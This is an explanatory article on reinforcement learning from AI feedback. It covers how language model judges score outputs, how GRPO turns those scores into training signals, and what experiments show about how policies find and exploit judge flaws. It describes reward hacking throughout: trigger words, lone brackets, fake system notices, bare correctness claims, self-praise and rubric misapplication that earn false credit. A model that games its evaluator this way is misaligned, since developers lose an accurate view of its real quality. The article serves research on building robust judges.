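# Training language model judges that resist reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback

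## How a language model judge supplies the reward in training

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a second model's judgement, instead of a person's, to decide which outputs to reinforce when training a language model. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model that evaluates its outputs is called the judge. Developers use RLAIF late in training, once the model writes fluently, and especially for work that a simple program can't grade, such as advice, essays and long research reports.

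A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Likely text is not always true, safe or useful, and Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, describe next-token training as only an indirect proxy for the qualities people want in a whole response. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) produces a whole response, an evaluator gives it a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make responses with high rewards more probable. For arithmetic, the evaluator can be a few lines of code that compare the final figure with an answer key, but there is no answer key for something like a letter of condolence.

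### Origins

Until 2022, when a task had no answer key, the reward usually came from human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains against that model's scores. This typically takes tens of thousands of human comparisons. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model to make some of the comparisons. They wrote sixteen short principles, and for each pair of replies to a provocative request, they asked the model which reply better fitted a randomly chosen principle. They combined the resulting 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and trained one reward model on both sets. They said they wanted to make human supervision more efficient, not to eliminate it.

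Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google compared RLAIF directly with RLHF in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which the Anthropic work had not done. On summarisation, human evaluators preferred the RLAIF policy's output to that of the same model before reinforcement learning 71% of the time. The figure for RLHF was 73%, and the difference was not statistically significant. They estimated that a label from a model cost about $0.06, compared with $0.67 for one from a person. They also tried a method, now common, in which a language model scores each answer directly while the policy trains, without a separate reward model.

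Judges usually work alongside programs that check answers. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes a typical setup, with rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, model-based verifiers for science and mathematics, and a judge that compares answers on tasks where they can't be checked. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), one model is both the policy and the judge, and it learns to generate and evaluate at the same time from a small set of human annotations.

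### One training step

A baseline in *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) is a simple example of the direct arrangement. The judge is Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, and its weights stay fixed throughout training. Each step starts with prompts, such as "Why does bread go stale?" The policy writes four answers to each prompt, which differ because generation involves chance. The training software then builds a judge prompt for each answer, containing the question, that answer and a reference answer.

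The judge prompt also contains instructions. In a representative template from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge must rate the response for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, write a step-by-step analysis, and end with a whole number from 1 to 10. The software extracts this number and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. The training algorithm receives only the rescaled number as the reward for each answer, and none of the analysis.

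Most of the experiments with judges in the loop turn these numbers into a policy update with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each answer with its siblings, meaning the other answers to the same prompt. For a group of *G* answers with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of answer *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

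where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread. Suppose the judge scores the four answers about bread 9, 6, 5 and 4, and the software divides by ten. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.187, so the best answer has an advantage of (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.187, or about +1.60. The right-hand half of the table shows the same group with one change: the judge falls for the worst answer, D, and scores it 9.

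| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Reward, D misjudged | Advantage, D misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +1.60 | 0.9 | +0.98 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.6 | −0.70 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.53 | 0.5 | −1.26 |
| D | 0.4 | −1.07 | 0.9 | +0.98 |

One wrong score changes all four advantages. Training now reinforces D, the bad answer, as strongly as the good one, and it makes the two other answers less likely, though both were better than D.

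Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The algorithm raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can go, and a penalty grows as the policy's output probabilities drift from those of a reference copy. The updated policy then writes answers to the next batch of prompts.

Only differences within the group count, so a judge that adds two points to every score does no harm, as long as the scale has room for them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on questions where nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail. If a judge marks answers simply right or wrong and accepts four out of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of 1. If it accepts only one out of eight,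 that answer's advantage is about 2.65. So if the judge accepts only one answer to a very hard question, and does so by mistake, training reinforces that answer unusually strongly.

GRPO also explains part of the demand for automatic judges. The original DeepSeekMath run sampled 64 answers per question from a pool of about 144,000 questions. One full pass would require more than nine million scores, and the answers can't be scored in advance because the policy writes them during training.

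Other algorithms can also use a judge's output. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) train story-writing policies with online direct preference optimization (online DPO). The policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks one without needing to give a numerical score, and the update raises the probability of the chosen story relative to the rejected one.

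### Scalar reward models and generative judges

The reward model in the Anthropic work was a scalar one, and scalar models remain the main alternative to a judge that produces text. *RRC* (2026) describes the usual construction. A pre-trained language model processes the prompt and the response, and a single added layer converts its final internal representation into a number. Training uses pairs in which a person or a model has preferred one response, *y*_w, to another, *y*_l. Lee and colleagues give the standard loss:

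$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is about 0.31 if the model scores the preferred response one point higher than the other, and about 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. Training therefore raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's, and the model applies the criteria people had in mind only to the extent that training has encoded them in its weights.

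A generative judge outputs text, as an ordinary language model does, and the software derives the reward from that output. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, distinguishes judges whose reward comes from the probability of particular tokens from judges that write a critique. The direct method of Lee and colleagues uses token probabilities. It averages the scores from 1 to 10, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. If a judge puts 20% on 6, 50% on 7 and 30% on 8, the reward is 7.1, a finer score than a whole number allows. Writing a critique takes more computation, since the judge must generate perhaps hundreds of tokens before its verdict.

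Scalar models take little compute, as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) notes, but they don't explicitly explain why one response is better than another. Developers can inspect a language model judge's written verdict, and they can change its criteria by editing its instructions, without collecting new preference data. Raychev and colleagues add that generating text lets the judge draw on knowledge from pre-training and reason before deciding. These advantages don't guarantee a better reward, because a judge can write a sensible critique and still give the wrong score.

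### Judge formats

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and influential study, set out three formats for language model judges that are still standard. In single-answer grading, the judge receives one answer and gives it a score, as in the bread example. This format takes the least compute, with one call to the judge per answer, but it can miss small differences between good answers, and absolute scores tend to shift when developers change the judge model.

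In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers side by side and picks the better one, which suits fine distinctions. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size, from 6 for four answers to 120 for sixteen. The order of presentation can also affect the verdict, so careful set-ups judge each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgements. To get rewards for GRPO from pairs, a system can count how often each answer wins. *MatrixReward* (2026) tests several methods that judge every pair in a group. *Step 3.5 Flash* avoids the quadratic growth by comparing each answer with one fixed answer.

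A reference answer in the prompt gives the judge something to check responses against. The 2023 study tested this on ten mathematics questions, showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4, then the strongest model available, accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When it first solved each problem separately and then received its own solution as a reference, it failed in only 3 of 20. The sample is tiny and the model has long been superseded, but the result suggests that a model can fail to notice a wrong solution to a problem it is able to solve.

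Rubrics came into wide use later. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, often specific to one prompt, which the judge checks one by one. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), where the policies write research reports, the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, the software rescales that to between 0 and 1, and the rubric reward is the average weighted by importance:

$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

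If a rubric has three criteria with weights 3, 2 and 1, a report that fully meets the first, half meets the second and fails the third earns (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 6, or about 0.67. *DR Tulu* (2025), whose judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, argues that concrete criteria leave less room for a judge's biases and give steadier scores from run to run. Some systems use rubrics more loosely. For example, a second baseline in *Rethinking Reward Supervision* puts the whole rubric into the judge prompt and gets one overall score.

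### Proxy reward and real quality

In every format, the policy receives a score that stands in for the quality the training is meant to produce. Suppose a hotel manager wants clean rooms and pays cleaners a bonus for each room that passes inspection. The inspector looks for a smooth bedspread and the smell of cleaning fluid. The inspector's pass is the proxy reward, the score that drives the cleaners' behaviour. Now and then the owner pulls back the sheets in a few rooms. The owner is a reference evaluator, because these findings are used only to monitor cleanliness and don't affect anyone's bonus. Passing a dirty room is a false positive, and failing a clean room because an open window has let the smell out is a false negative. Over some months, the cleaners learn that a squirt of fluid and a tight bedspread are enough to pass. The pass rate then rises while the rooms get dirtier, which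 is reward hacking.

Reward hacking in a language model means that the proxy reward rises because the policy exploits flaws in the reward, while real quality stalls or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects it to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A policy can exploit these flaws without intending to. If answers with an empty flourish score above their group's average, GRPO makes the flourish more frequent. Bai and colleagues saw a mild case in 2022. When they trained for too long, their policy could add stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

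The usual way to test a judge is to collect answers, establish which are good, and count how often the judge agrees. This measures accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but in training the judge's own scores change which answers the policy writes next. For example, a judge might be right about 96% of ordinary answers and always wrong about answers that cite an invented authority. If such answers make up 1% of the test set, the judge's measured accuracy is 95%. If training teaches the policy to cite invented authorities in 60% of its answers, the judge's accuracy falls to about 38%, even though its weights and instructions are the same. Raychev and colleagues call judges evaluators when they score a fixed distribution and rewarders when they are used inside an optimisation loop. A judge is robust enough for training if its scores stay tied to real quality while a policy is learning to raise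 them.

Experiments can seldom measure real quality directly, so they use a reference evaluator instead, which may also be fallible. Raychev and colleagues use a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit users' votes on pairs of short stories. It agrees with those votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Humans wrote the stories in those pairs, and nobody knows how well the model would match readers' opinions of stories from a heavily trained policy.

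## How a policy finds and exploits a judge's errors

Two judges with the same error rate can train very different policies. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concludes that the harm depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it. Most of the controlled evidence comes from arithmetic, mathematics and code, where an answer key or tests can measure real quality while a faulty judge supplies the reward.

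### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. For example, a judge that tossed a coin for each wrong answer and accepted it on heads would make random errors. An error is systematic if its probability also depends on some feature of the question or answer, such as a keyword or layout.

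The false positive rate is the share of bad answers that the judge accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of good answers that it rejects. Random errors leave both rates constant during training because they don't depend on what the policy writes. Systematic errors are triggered by a feature of the answer, so the rates can change as the policy learns to produce or avoid that feature. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce the triggering feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

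A policy can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes even when they follow no pattern, as long as the judge repeats them. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One of their artificial graders accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, but always gave the same verdict on the same wrong answer to the same question. By the end of training, it accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35–36% on new questions, about the rate expected by chance. The policy had memorised which wrong answers earned a reward for each training question.

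Errors about a whole kind of question did carry over to new questions. In these experiments, an accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. One judge, set to a strict threshold, rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama-3.1-8B was tested on former-state capitals that it had known beforehand but hadn't been trained on, and it refused to name 98% of them. It still knew most of them, since it gave the right capital about 94% of the time when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know". They then took a more lenient grader and changed only its verdicts on those twelve answers. The refusal rate rose from 5% with all twelve accepted to 90% with all twelve rejected. Because there were 750 training questions, twelve wrong verdicts would barely lower a judge's measured accuracy.

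### Why random errors mostly slow training

Suppose a judge gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and its errors are random. A good answer earns 1 − FNR on average, where FNR is the false negative rate, and a bad answer earns FPR, the false positive rate. The gap between them is

$$J = 1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}$$

Statisticians know this quantity as Youden's index. If a share *p* of the policy's answers are bad, the average reward is

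$$(1-p)(1-\mathrm{FNR}) + p\,\mathrm{FPR} = (1-\mathrm{FNR}) - pJ$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, so on average a good answer ends up *pJ* above zero and a bad answer (1 − *p*)*J* below it. With a perfect judge, *J* is 1 and these distances are *p* and 1 − *p*. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by *J*, and the update still favours good answers as long as *J* is positive.

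Gupta and Joshi cite a language model judge with a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its *J* is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or about 0.50. A right answer earns 0.838 on average and a wrong one earns 0.336. If half the policy's answers are right, the mean reward is 0.587, so right answers earn 0.251 more than the mean, compared with 0.5 more under a perfect judge. The signal is about half as strong, so training should take roughly twice as many steps, provided the errors are random.

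In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) extend this analysis to GRPO's division by the standard deviation σ, which makes the gap *J*/σ. The sign of *J* still determines the direction of training. When *J* is zero, the judge accepts good and bad answers equally often and the policy drifts. When it is negative, training makes bad answers more common. To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and reversed the verdicts of the true tests at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

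| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results change sharply at a *J* of zero, as the theory predicts. But of the two judges with a *J* of 0.3, the one with many false positives trained the worse policy, so *J* alone doesn't determine the result even when every error is random.

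The theory also predicts that a noisy judge will eventually produce the same policy as a perfect one, but these runs stopped after 1,410 steps, too early to test this. Gupta and Joshi point out that the usual penalty for drifting from a reference copy can hold the policy at a level that depends on *J*, in which case longer training may not close the gap. Tolerance for noise also varies between models. In one study they review, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions reduced a Qwen model's score on MATH-500 only from 75.85% to 72.02%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where *J* is 0.4 and the formula predicts only slow learning.

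### When the policy can trigger the error

The derivation assumes that every bad answer has the same chance of fooling the judge. If some kinds are more likely to fool it than others, a judge with a high *J* can still reward the wrong behavior. Suppose half of a policy's answers are good, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones. It rejects every bad answer except the 2% that cite an invented authority, which it always accepts. This judge looks excellent, with a false positive rate of 2% and a *J* of 0.88.

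The average reward is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 1, or 0.46. A good answer earns 0.44 more than that on average, an ordinary bad answer earns 0.46 less, and a bad answer with an invented authority earns 0.54 more. Training therefore reinforces the trick more strongly than it reinforces good answers. If the trick spreads to 95% of bad answers, the false positive rate rises to 95% and *J* falls to −0.05. Like accuracy on a fixed set of answers, a *J* measured before training describes only the policy that existed then. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may drift and that their equation gives the direction of learning at a single moment. According to Gupta and Joshi, no corresponding theory yet exists for errors the policy can trigger.

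Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a program that had the correct answers. They planted one error at a time in the program, which was otherwise perfect, so they could track true accuracy throughout training. The table gives the share of sums each model got right on a single attempt.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
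| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No error | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

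The 85.6% and the 0.6% are the final results of two separate runs that started from the same model. With the "python" trigger, the Qwen model ended far below its starting 20.6%. A checker that accepted a random half of all wrong answers lowered its score by about three points. The pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

Systematic false negatives did much less damage, because the policy could avoid them and still answer correctly. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to add repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both models then kept improving at arithmetic.

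Rewarding "Certainly" and rewarding "python" affected accuracy differently because of what else the policy wrote alongside each word. When rewarded for "Certainly", it opened with the word and then mostly worked the sum correctly. Its accuracy stalled because there was little left to learn from once nearly every answer earned full reward. With "python" as the rewarded word, the policy wrote something that looked like a program, followed by a made-up output. Training reinforced this whole way of answering, which got the sums wrong.

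Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger *t*. They take the answers that contain the trigger, compute the advantage *A*\* that a perfect checker would have given each, and average:

$$C(t) = \mathrm{mean}\big(A^*(y) \text{ over all answers } y \text{ containing } t\big)$$

A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group. They trained 51 further policies, each with a different three-word phrase as its trigger, and found that the outcome depended mainly on this value and on how often the phrase appeared at the start. Four of the phrases show the range:

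| Trigger phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Both phrases with a negative value were associated with poor answers, but only the more common one ruined the policy, which ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving anything. The other, "Let me verify," faded before training could amplify it. An already tuned Qwen model is an even clearer example, because it never wrote the word "python" during training and so was not harmed by the checker's worst flaw.

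The flaw also has to work reliably for the policy to exploit it. When the "python" trigger fired only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, and training went almost as well as with no error. This is probably because a correct answer always earned a reward of 1, so as correct answers became common, the trick's average reward of 0.5 fell below the group's mean.

### Exposure

These results suggest that auditing the judge alone can't show which flaw a policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, account for both the judge and the policy with a measure called exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded examples of a flawed pattern in one training step. It equals the number of answers per step, times the share of answers in which the policy produces the pattern, times the judge's false positive rate on that pattern.

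Suppose a policy samples 256 answers per training step, and its judge has two flaws. In 2% of the answers, the policy only claims to be correct, and the judge accepts 60% of these. In another 1%, the policy writes only a single bracket, and the judge accepts 90% of these.

| Pattern | Produced | Accepted | Rewarded examples per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 2% | 60% | 256 × 0.02 × 0.60 ≈ 3.1 |
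| Lone bracket | 1% | 90% | 256 × 0.01 × 0.90 ≈ 2.3 |

Based on exposure, the policy should exploit the bare claim before the bracket, because training reinforces the bare claim more often. Someone who tested only the judge would worry most about the bracket.

Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A language model judge compared each answer with the reference and supplied the only reward, while a rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, recorded which answers were correct. They used seven judges and 14 families of empty or manipulative answers that earlier studies had found some judges accept, such as "{", "Thought process:" and a fake system notice. They measured how often each judge accepted each string across 471 problems.

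The policy almost never produced these patterns on its own (only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers fell into any of the 14 families), so Lyu and colleagues planted them beforehand by replacing some of the examples in a short round of fine-tuning. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated the shares between runs so that a pattern could be common in one run and rare in another while the judge's error on it stayed the same. They recorded every exposure score before training began.

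A pattern counted as exploited when the share of wrong but accepted answers of that type rose by at least five percentage points in two successive evaluations. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest false positive rate in only 6, and it was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2. The step at which exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. With the invented figures above, the fitted curve gives a start near step 89 for the bare claim and near step 119 for the bracket, if neither interfered with the other.

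False positive rates are still useful for the broader task of telling exploited patterns from unexploited ones. Across the 24 core runs, the false positive rate alone ranked a random exploited pattern above a random unexploited one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. The judge's ordinary accuracy was misleading. One judge, fine-tuned for checking answers, had a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 93.3% for the model it was fine-tuned from. But it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the original model did so on only 13%. Policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems, and the original model in one.

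Six further runs each had only two planted patterns, one that the policy produced more often and one that the judge accepted more often. In one run, the policy claimed authority for its answer 2.13% of the time, and the judge accepted 61% of these claims. The policy produced a fake explanation 0.59% of the time, and the judge accepted 90% of these. The exposures were 3.33 for the claim of authority and 1.35 for the fake explanation, and the policy exploited the claim of authority first, at step 60. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

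It doesn't predict what happens next. In three of those six runs, the other planted pattern took off 10, 20 or 130 steps later and had replaced the winner by step 300. One judge, for instance, accepted "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time. Once "{" fills almost every group, the average reward is close to 0.69, so another "{" gains nothing on average. An occasional "Thought process:" usually scores above that average, so it spreads. The pattern that collects rewards fastest wins early in training, but later the surviving pattern that the judge accepts most often has the advantage.

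For the same reason, closing a single loophole may delay exploitation only briefly. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited before. The policy found another pattern only 10 steps later than it had found the original in one run, and 20 steps later in the other.

These results come from one small policy, 300 steps of training, and patterns that the experimenters chose and planted. In the main runs, the planted strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than ordinary data would contain, though the runs with two patterns used 3% to 3.8%. A larger policy might find tricks outside the 14 families, and experimenters can't measure the exposure of tricks they haven't thought of. Planting is still partly realistic. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that fine-tuned six models on another model's work, 1.2% of which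 contained reward hacking, and two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

### Why hard prompts make exploitation easier

Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation in their main runs only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. They saw none on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even for patterns with exposures as high as 9.4.

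Much of this follows from the large advantage that GRPO gives a lone accepted answer. In a group of *G* answers where the judge accepts a share *q*, each accepted answer has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(G-1)(1-q)}{G\,q}}$$

On a hard problem, a trick may be the only one of eight answers that the judge accepts, which gives it an advantage of about 2.5 (or 2.65 with the standard deviation used earlier). On an easy problem, the trick may be one of six accepted answers, and its advantage is then about 0.54. Each success therefore pushes the policy toward the trick more than four times as strongly on the hard problem.

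In the experiment, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of early answers on hard problems and 61–67% on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems that it had on easy ones. The judges accepted the planted patterns at the same rate, 14.7%, on hard and easy problems.

Failed attempts count against a pattern, so on average it spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other answers. A trick that works 60% of the time is well above average on the hard problems, where the judge accepts 21% of all answers, and slightly below average on the easy ones, where it accepts 64%. Training would therefore spread the trick on the hard problems and slowly suppress it on the easy ones. Lyu and colleagues drew their hard and easy problems from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. If difficulty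 explains most of the gap, a judge's errors are most likely to be exploited on tasks the policy can rarely do properly, which are also the tasks where developers most want the policy to improve.

### How soon a policy finds a bias, and how fast the bias spreads

Judges of open-ended writing have subtler weaknesses than the one a lone bracket exploits. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test environment called CHERRL to study them. One judge scores each answer against a rubric, and another adds 0.5 to the score if it finds a single planted feature. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, trains on the total, while the rubric score alone serves as the reference for quality. That reference also comes from a language model, but when two of the researchers scored a sample of outputs by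 hand, their scores differed from it by only 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The four planted biases favoured particular words, a warm or reassuring closing, self-praise and a fixed three-part format. Each was tested on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. Exploitation was defined as starting when the total score had diverged from the rubric score and the favoured feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers.

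| Task | Bias | Exploitation begins | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Reassuring closing | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Reassuring closing | Never | – |
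| Health | Three-part format | Never | – |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with successful answers during the first 60 steps. A value of 0.53 means that the odds of finding self-praise in a successful answer were about half the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. Within each task, the policy found biases with higher ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature common in good answers along with those answers, whereas the reward for a feature typical of poor answers must first outweigh their lower rubric scores. This explanation resembles the conditional advantage in the arithmetic experiments. But the evidence comes from six runs, and the comparison doesn't control for how often the policy initially produced each feature. Wang and colleagues themselves say that the policy never exploited two of the biases because the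 features were rare.

A bias that the policy discovers early can still spread slowly. The three-part format took hold earlier than self-praise but spread more slowly. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy to produce each feature, it succeeded 100% of the time with particular words, 98.67% with a reassuring closing and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% with the format. The format seems to have spread slowly because the policy had trouble producing it.

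Changing the size of the bonus helps to separate how soon a policy discovers an exploit from how fast the exploit spreads. On health questions, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made the policy start exploiting particular words at step 70 instead of step 133. With the three-part format, a larger bonus also moved the start from step 316 to step 262, but the format took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% of answers whatever the bonus.

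The policy was slow to exploit a bonus for self-praise, but this bias did the most damage. Training without any planted bias raised the policy's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4. With the self-praise bonus, the score fell to 36.1, while the two biases that the policy found within 100 steps left it at 43.2 and 44.4. Self-praise also did the most damage on the instruction-following benchmark, where the score fell from 31.7 to 23.7. A developer who stopped checking either run at step 400 would have missed the self-praise.

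## When the judge rewards the wrong things

A better judge would not accept a lone bracket as an answer, but a more accurate judge can't fix every faulty reward. Suppose a policy answers the question "How should I treat a sprained ankle?" and the rubric asks for rest, ice, compression and raising the leg. The judge may misapply the rubric, for example by giving credit for compression to an answer that mentions only ice. The rubric itself may be incomplete. This one has no criterion about false claims, so an answer that covers all four points but also recommends a dangerous dose of painkiller earns full marks. The judge may also be biased, scoring one of two equally good answers higher because it reads more like the judge's own writing.

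Accuracy usually means how reliably a judge applies the standard it receives, so a more accurate judge misapplies fewer criteria. Higher accuracy can't help with the painkiller example, because a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would still award full marks. It also doesn't reliably remove the judge's own preferences, which can decide between answers that the standard treats as equal. An accuracy test can't detect those preferences because neither verdict is wrong.

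### Misapplied criteria

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated misapplied criteria from incomplete rubrics. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on open-ended medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. For every criterion *k*, with weight *w*_k, the judge gives a verdict *g*_k of 1 if it decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The reward is

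$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A positive weight marks something the answer should contain, and a negative weight marks something it should avoid. Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 5 to the correct diagnosis, 3 to advice to see a doctor and −2 to an invented statistic. An answer with the diagnosis, no advice and no invented statistic earns (5 + 0 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. The rubrics in the experiment had only positive weights, so they phrased prohibitions as requirements, such as containing no incorrect statements.

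The weak training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. Mahmoud and colleagues' reference evaluator was a panel of three frontier models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers but never supplied a reward, so any gap between its scores and the training judge's came from how the models applied the criteria.

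They measured the gap with an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they looked for newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge now accepted but had rejected at the previous check. Let *N*_k be 1 for a newly credited criterion and *J*_k be 1 if all three panel members reject it. Then, summing over all the test questions,

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

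If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20, and the panel unanimously rejects criteria that account for 8 of that, the rate is 40%. It measures how much of the policy's apparent new learning is false credit.

| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
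| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts wrongly credited a criterion. By the end of training, wrong credits made up about two-thirds of its new credits by weight. Medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same trend under the weak judge, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 percentage points.

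The policy trained with the weak judge improved at first. The panel's medical score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the policy's score rose from 21.4 to a peak of 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 and kept nearly all of that gain. The weak judge's own scores did not show the peak, although Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning signal in the policy's probabilities.

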